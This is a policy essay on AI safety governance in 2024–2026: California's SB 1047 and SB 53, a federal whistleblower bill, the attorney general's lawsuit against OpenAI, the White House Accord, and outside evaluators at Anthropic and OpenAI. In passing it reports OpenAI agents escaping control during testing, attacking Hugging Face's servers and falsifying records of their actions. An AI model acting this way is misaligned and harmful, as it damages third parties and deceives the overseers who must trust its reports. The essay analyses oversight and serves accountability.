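State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against severe dangers and keep the ability to shut a model down. The April 16 text already had a whistleblower clause. A later version added the state's Labor Commissioner to the officials who could receive reports and barred developers from using terms of employment to block those reports.

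Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes part of his message, and nothing in that part concerns whistleblowers. Wiener brought the whistleblower clause back in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

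| | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors or unpaid advisers working on dangerous capabilities | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they could report | Breaches of the bill's safety rules | A risk of death or serious injury to over 100 people, or over $1 billion in damage, and false statements about managing it | Danger from a risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, and breaches of the law |
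| To whom | The attorney general, or an anonymous channel in the company | The attorney general, federal authorities, or a colleague able to investigate | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee able to investigate |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, calls the people in the last column "covered employees". Only they can report a danger that breaks no law, and the danger must come from a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

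Other employees rely on the older California statute, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to the government or within the company. SB 53 made that protection more useful by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about doing so. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a promised test can therefore report it to the attorney general under the older statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees previously had no protection for correcting such statements.

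The law does not protect contractors, though AI companies often hire them to test models. Like the older statute, it doesn't cover disclosures to the press or to private evaluators, and LawAI doubts that the term "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI, so staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta may have had none of the new rights.

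The threshold is high. SB 53 would have protected the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives in 2026 about poor monitoring only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring could contribute to a catastrophe on that scale or that OpenAI was breaking the law, for instance by ignoring its own framework. A fear that agents might break into another company's servers would probably not have been enough.

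An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong case in court, because once they show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the employee can also sue for damages.

### The federal bill

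Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest of the current proposals.

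OpenAI reportedly dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Her concerns would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. They might have met the standard in Grassley's bill if she had taken them to a recipient the bill covers.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. Congress could also weaken California's SB 53, which by its own terms gives way to federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

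### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, had more power over OpenAI than any senator did. They supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up its old structure. In October 2025 they agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The company's directors had to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general also required the following.

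- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and receive its information.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must be people who do not sit on the company's board.

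While they were still negotiating, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI that its safeguards had not worked, citing a young Californian who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Although the letter was about product failures, their conditions dealt with conduct.

The chair's right to attend meetings would have helped the directors of 2023, who felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. The officials may not have had those directors in mind, since they would have reviewed any conversion of a charity this large. The conditions also leave a gap, because a power to stop releases would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models.

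### A subpoena, two inquiries and a lawsuit

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called on OpenAI's managers to take responsibility for the hacks, blaming the people in charge for a product failure.

At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan. The focus on practices suggests that the FTC is interested in the companies' conduct. But the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's silence about the German wiki can't fully explain the inquiry, because Anthropic had no part in either. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic over military contracts since February, so a political motive is hard to rule out.

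Bonta issued his subpoena the same week, as part of an investigation into cybersecurity incidents and risks linked to OpenAI's models. He sued OpenAI on November 16. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the July attack as evidence about OpenAI's conduct. Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames "an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models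 in secure environments with robust monitoring.

Bonta made two allegations that the public would not have expected from OpenAI's earlier announcements. He said the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure of 100 or more in OpenAI's October announcement referred to organisations it had notified, not incidents. He also said the company had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI's response to the investigation became a reason for the lawsuit.

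No court has yet ruled on these claims, and at least one is loosely worded. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published account attributes the discovery more to a later alert on its own network.

### The White House Accord and the case for self-regulation

The federal government took a gentler approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

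The companies have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Accord covers five companies that had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack, so it looks more like a response to fear of the technology than to OpenAI's conduct. Still, requiring outside auditors suggests that a company's own word is not enough.

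*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The best argument for voluntary rules is speed. The Accord gave companies three months to hire auditors, while an early version of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030. Two weeks before the Accord was signed, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress on what to do. The comparison makes the Accord look slightly better than it should, because that lack of consensus was partly due to Trump's own opposition to regulation.

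Defenders of voluntary rules also point to expertise and confidentiality. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them, and LawAI warned that California's agencies would need specialist help even to assess the reports they receive. Companies may also tell a chosen auditor things they would not put in a government file, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. But a law can protect secrets too. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish and exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

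The October firings gave critics an example against the Accord. Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah set out the dates in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026). On September 12, Altman called giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. On September 29, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord. Two days later, by their account, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged disclosures to outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The article concludes that under voluntary rules a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

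Koch and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, and Turner had left Google DeepMind in protest, so none of them is neutral. OpenAI says the three people it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. The argument doesn't depend on whether they did, because OpenAI alone decided what the evaluators could learn in either case. But the firings are weaker evidence for laws like California's SB 53, which does not protect staff who talk to private evaluators or give those evaluators any right to see a company's records. A law would have to do at least one of those things to change what happened in October.

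The two sides may disagree less than their statements suggest. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the Accord legal force. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg defended the Accord's layers of auditing, saying the companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

### Did the revelations cause these measures?

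SB 1047's whistleblower clause was in the bill a month before Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, so the agreements cannot have prompted it. Altman's dismissal came early enough to have influenced the clause, but the findings at the start of the April text concern weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, not how any company behaves. The later ban on using employment terms to block whistleblower reports could have been either a reaction to the Vox articles or ordinary redrafting.

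The link to SB 53 is clearer. The bill's sponsors, including the nonprofit Encode, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies' broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop staff from warning the government. In the passage the committee quoted, the sponsors did not say which companies used such agreements, and they named OpenAI only as one of the companies that already had an internal process for reporting concerns. Their other main argument was that dangerous practices at AI companies may be legal and so fall outside existing whistleblower law. That argument had appeared in the "Right to Warn" letter and did not depend on any scandal. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) also connected the law to concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. The revelations probably strengthened supporters' case for an existing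 proposal.

By April 2025, the committee had received no timely opposition to SB 53, which then contained only the whistleblower clause and a plan for public computing power. Business groups objected after Wiener added rules on transparency and incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes he made "to address opposition concerns": he removed the audits and the protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill.

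SB 53's narrower definition of a reportable incident mattered a year later. The April 2024 text of SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report a critical failure of its technical controls, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under SB 53, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions, so the July attack might qualify, but a company could reasonably argue that it did not. On the first page of his complaint, Bonta relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53.

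Lobbying weakened SB 53, but a visible incident moved officials faster than the revelations of 2024 had. Those revelations led to letters and to a complaint with no known result. Within four months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced an FTC inquiry and a state lawsuit, and *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also kept quiet about related incidents in 2026, and because the attack, unlike the exit agreements, let prosecutors point to damage to outsiders.

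Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. If they were right, the resignation did more to prompt the bill than the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents. But the researcher reportedly left over fears that AI was getting out of control, which is a warning about the technology and not necessarily an accusation against Anthropic.

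## Whether promises and outside checks restore credibility

California's SB 53 gives private evaluators no right to see a company's records, so much of what outsiders know about safety work still depends on what developers choose to share. Developers whose claims people doubt can offer five main kinds of assurance, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Assurance | What a dishonest developer could still hide | What a careless developer could still miss |
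|---|---|---|
| A statement | Almost anything | Whether the statement is true |
| A written policy | Whether staff follow it | Dangers the policy does not mention |
| A published record, such as a system card | Results it left out | Faults its own tests did not find |
| Outside inspection | Whatever is outside the agreed scope or redacted | Faults the inspectors lack the time or methods to find |
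| Penalties it cannot waive | Breaches that nobody reports or can prove | Harms that break no rule |

Even an unverified statement has some value, because later evidence can contradict it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own claims about secure testing.

### Two attempts to score the promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises.

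OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

OpenAI ranked first in the year its exit agreements became public and its Superalignment team closed. Neither event could directly lower its score, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves and excluded leaks and press reports. They thought this was fairer because each company could control its own score, but it makes the score a better measure of disclosure than of behaviour. A zero may mean only that a company published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may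 have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights.

The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), examined the promises themselves. It scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

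Much of the shortfall in those marks was avoidable, even in such a young field, because a company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers decision-making, audits, board oversight, transparency and risk culture. The median there was 20%, while the best practices combined would have earned 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic got 75%. With such an executive, the OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring might have been able to raise the problem with someone who was not trying to meet a release date.

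Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for companies improving their own practices than for outsiders trying to hold them to account. Their study has a weakness similar to the first one's. It scored whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a company could raise its score by adding commitments and then ignoring them.

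### Promises that changed

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument for this clause is reasonable. If a rival's unprotected model already helps people make weapons, strict limits on OpenAI's model will annoy its users and stop few attackers. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all.

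Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its policy since 2023 had been to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and a set of public safety goals.

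Anthropic said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

The 2023 policy was partly a guess about tests that nobody had designed yet. Keeping a rule one has come to think harmful, just to look consistent, would show little integrity. Anthropic announced and explained the change, and has since published two risk reports.

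On the other hand, it was obvious in 2023, not just in 2026, that Anthropic's rivals might not stop. A promise to pause matters most when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. If the company can withdraw the promise once that disadvantage becomes clear, outsiders never had much reason to rely on it.

I find the second argument stronger as far as promises to stop are concerned, and outsiders should now discount those heavily.

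The revision is a much weaker reason to doubt the facts Anthropic reports, because the company was open about what it was changing. Not every company has been open about its changes. In a study that predates Anthropic's revision, Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. When a company published no record of its changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

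SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. It also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Each fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. The law may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since specific promises are easier to break.

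### Letting inspectors in

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal them.

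Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The terms differed considerably, even between two pieces of METR's work at Anthropic.

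| | METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October | METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, November | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Selected models, records and approved staff |
| Company's control over publication | Could veto or redact the review | Could redact non-public information | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
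| What the evaluator can tell readers | That Anthropic made no redactions | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals limited its findings |

The October terms came from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who had agreed to them before Anthropic's announcement.

OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot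 tell Apollo about a skipped test without the company finding out, and few are likely to try after the dismissals in October.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praising OpenAI's choice of evaluators, but he thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise".

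OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. METR has a fairly broad role in the pilot. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. But on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

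Access does not make an evaluator independent, either. SE Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to the people it was checking. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar connections might have to refuse an audit. The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank cannot revoke its regulator's authority. But the social ties have evidently not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic.

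### What METR found at Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. Anthropic was less certain in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

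The public wording may have been accurate, but it made the result sound further from two than it was and left out Anthropic's own doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

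METR's wider study lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

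That estimate does not directly contradict Anthropic's August statement, because Anthropic estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR estimated the total increase in the rate of progress from all causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the rate doubled, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. But the earlier period METR used for comparison already included some help from AI, so the full effect could be larger.

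Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

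### Secrecy and publication

Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This argument is stronger here than for most secrets, because evidence of how a company made its research twice as fast also partly shows others how to do the same, and a faster race is one of the dangers METR was studying. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help people misuse its models. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

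The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot see how much each motive contributed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A company could also use a sound reason for secrecy to hide something embarrassing. METR's right to say which findings depended on redacted evidence limits that risk, but someone still has to judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

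Cotra (2026) argued for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which appeared six weeks before the Anthropic study. She had worked on METR's Hugging Face report but wrote in a personal capacity. She argued that competitors learn about one another's safety methods mostly from public documents, and that scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, need the evidence to help set standards. Publication also lets readers judge whether an evaluator investigated carefully or went easy on the developer, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

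Cotra accepted that some redaction was unavoidable. Publishing the redacted material later could partly satisfy both sides, because training methods lose commercial value as rivals catch up, while evidence about whether an evaluator judged well stays useful. In the meantime, a second reader with no tie to the company, such as a government institute, could check the redactions. Neither arrangement would help outsiders who need to decide immediately whether to object to a model.

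### Conduct and the safety of the technology

Suppose that 80 of 100 new models are safe and 20 are not. An honest developer uses a test that passes 95% of safe models and, by mistake, 20% of unsafe ones. It passes 76 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, so a model that passes has a 5% chance of being unsafe. A dishonest developer reports a pass whatever happens. Its report carries no information, and the chance that its model is unsafe stays at 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

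The honest developer's remaining 5% comes from the test, so better conduct would not remove it. Real tests may be much worse than this one. Cotra wrote that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Honest companies also miss problems. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, that the company did not notice for eleven months. The disclosure is evidence of Anthropic's candour, but candour did not prevent the gap.

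For the dishonest developer, the estimated chance that a model is unsafe returns to 20%, its level before the report. It does not rise to 100%, because a company that lies about its tests may still have built a safe model. Misconduct can push the estimate above 20% if it is evidence that the company is also careless with its models.

A developer can also support a true claim with a bad argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only that evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because its own later tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and nobody had publicly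 reported the model automating a key field.
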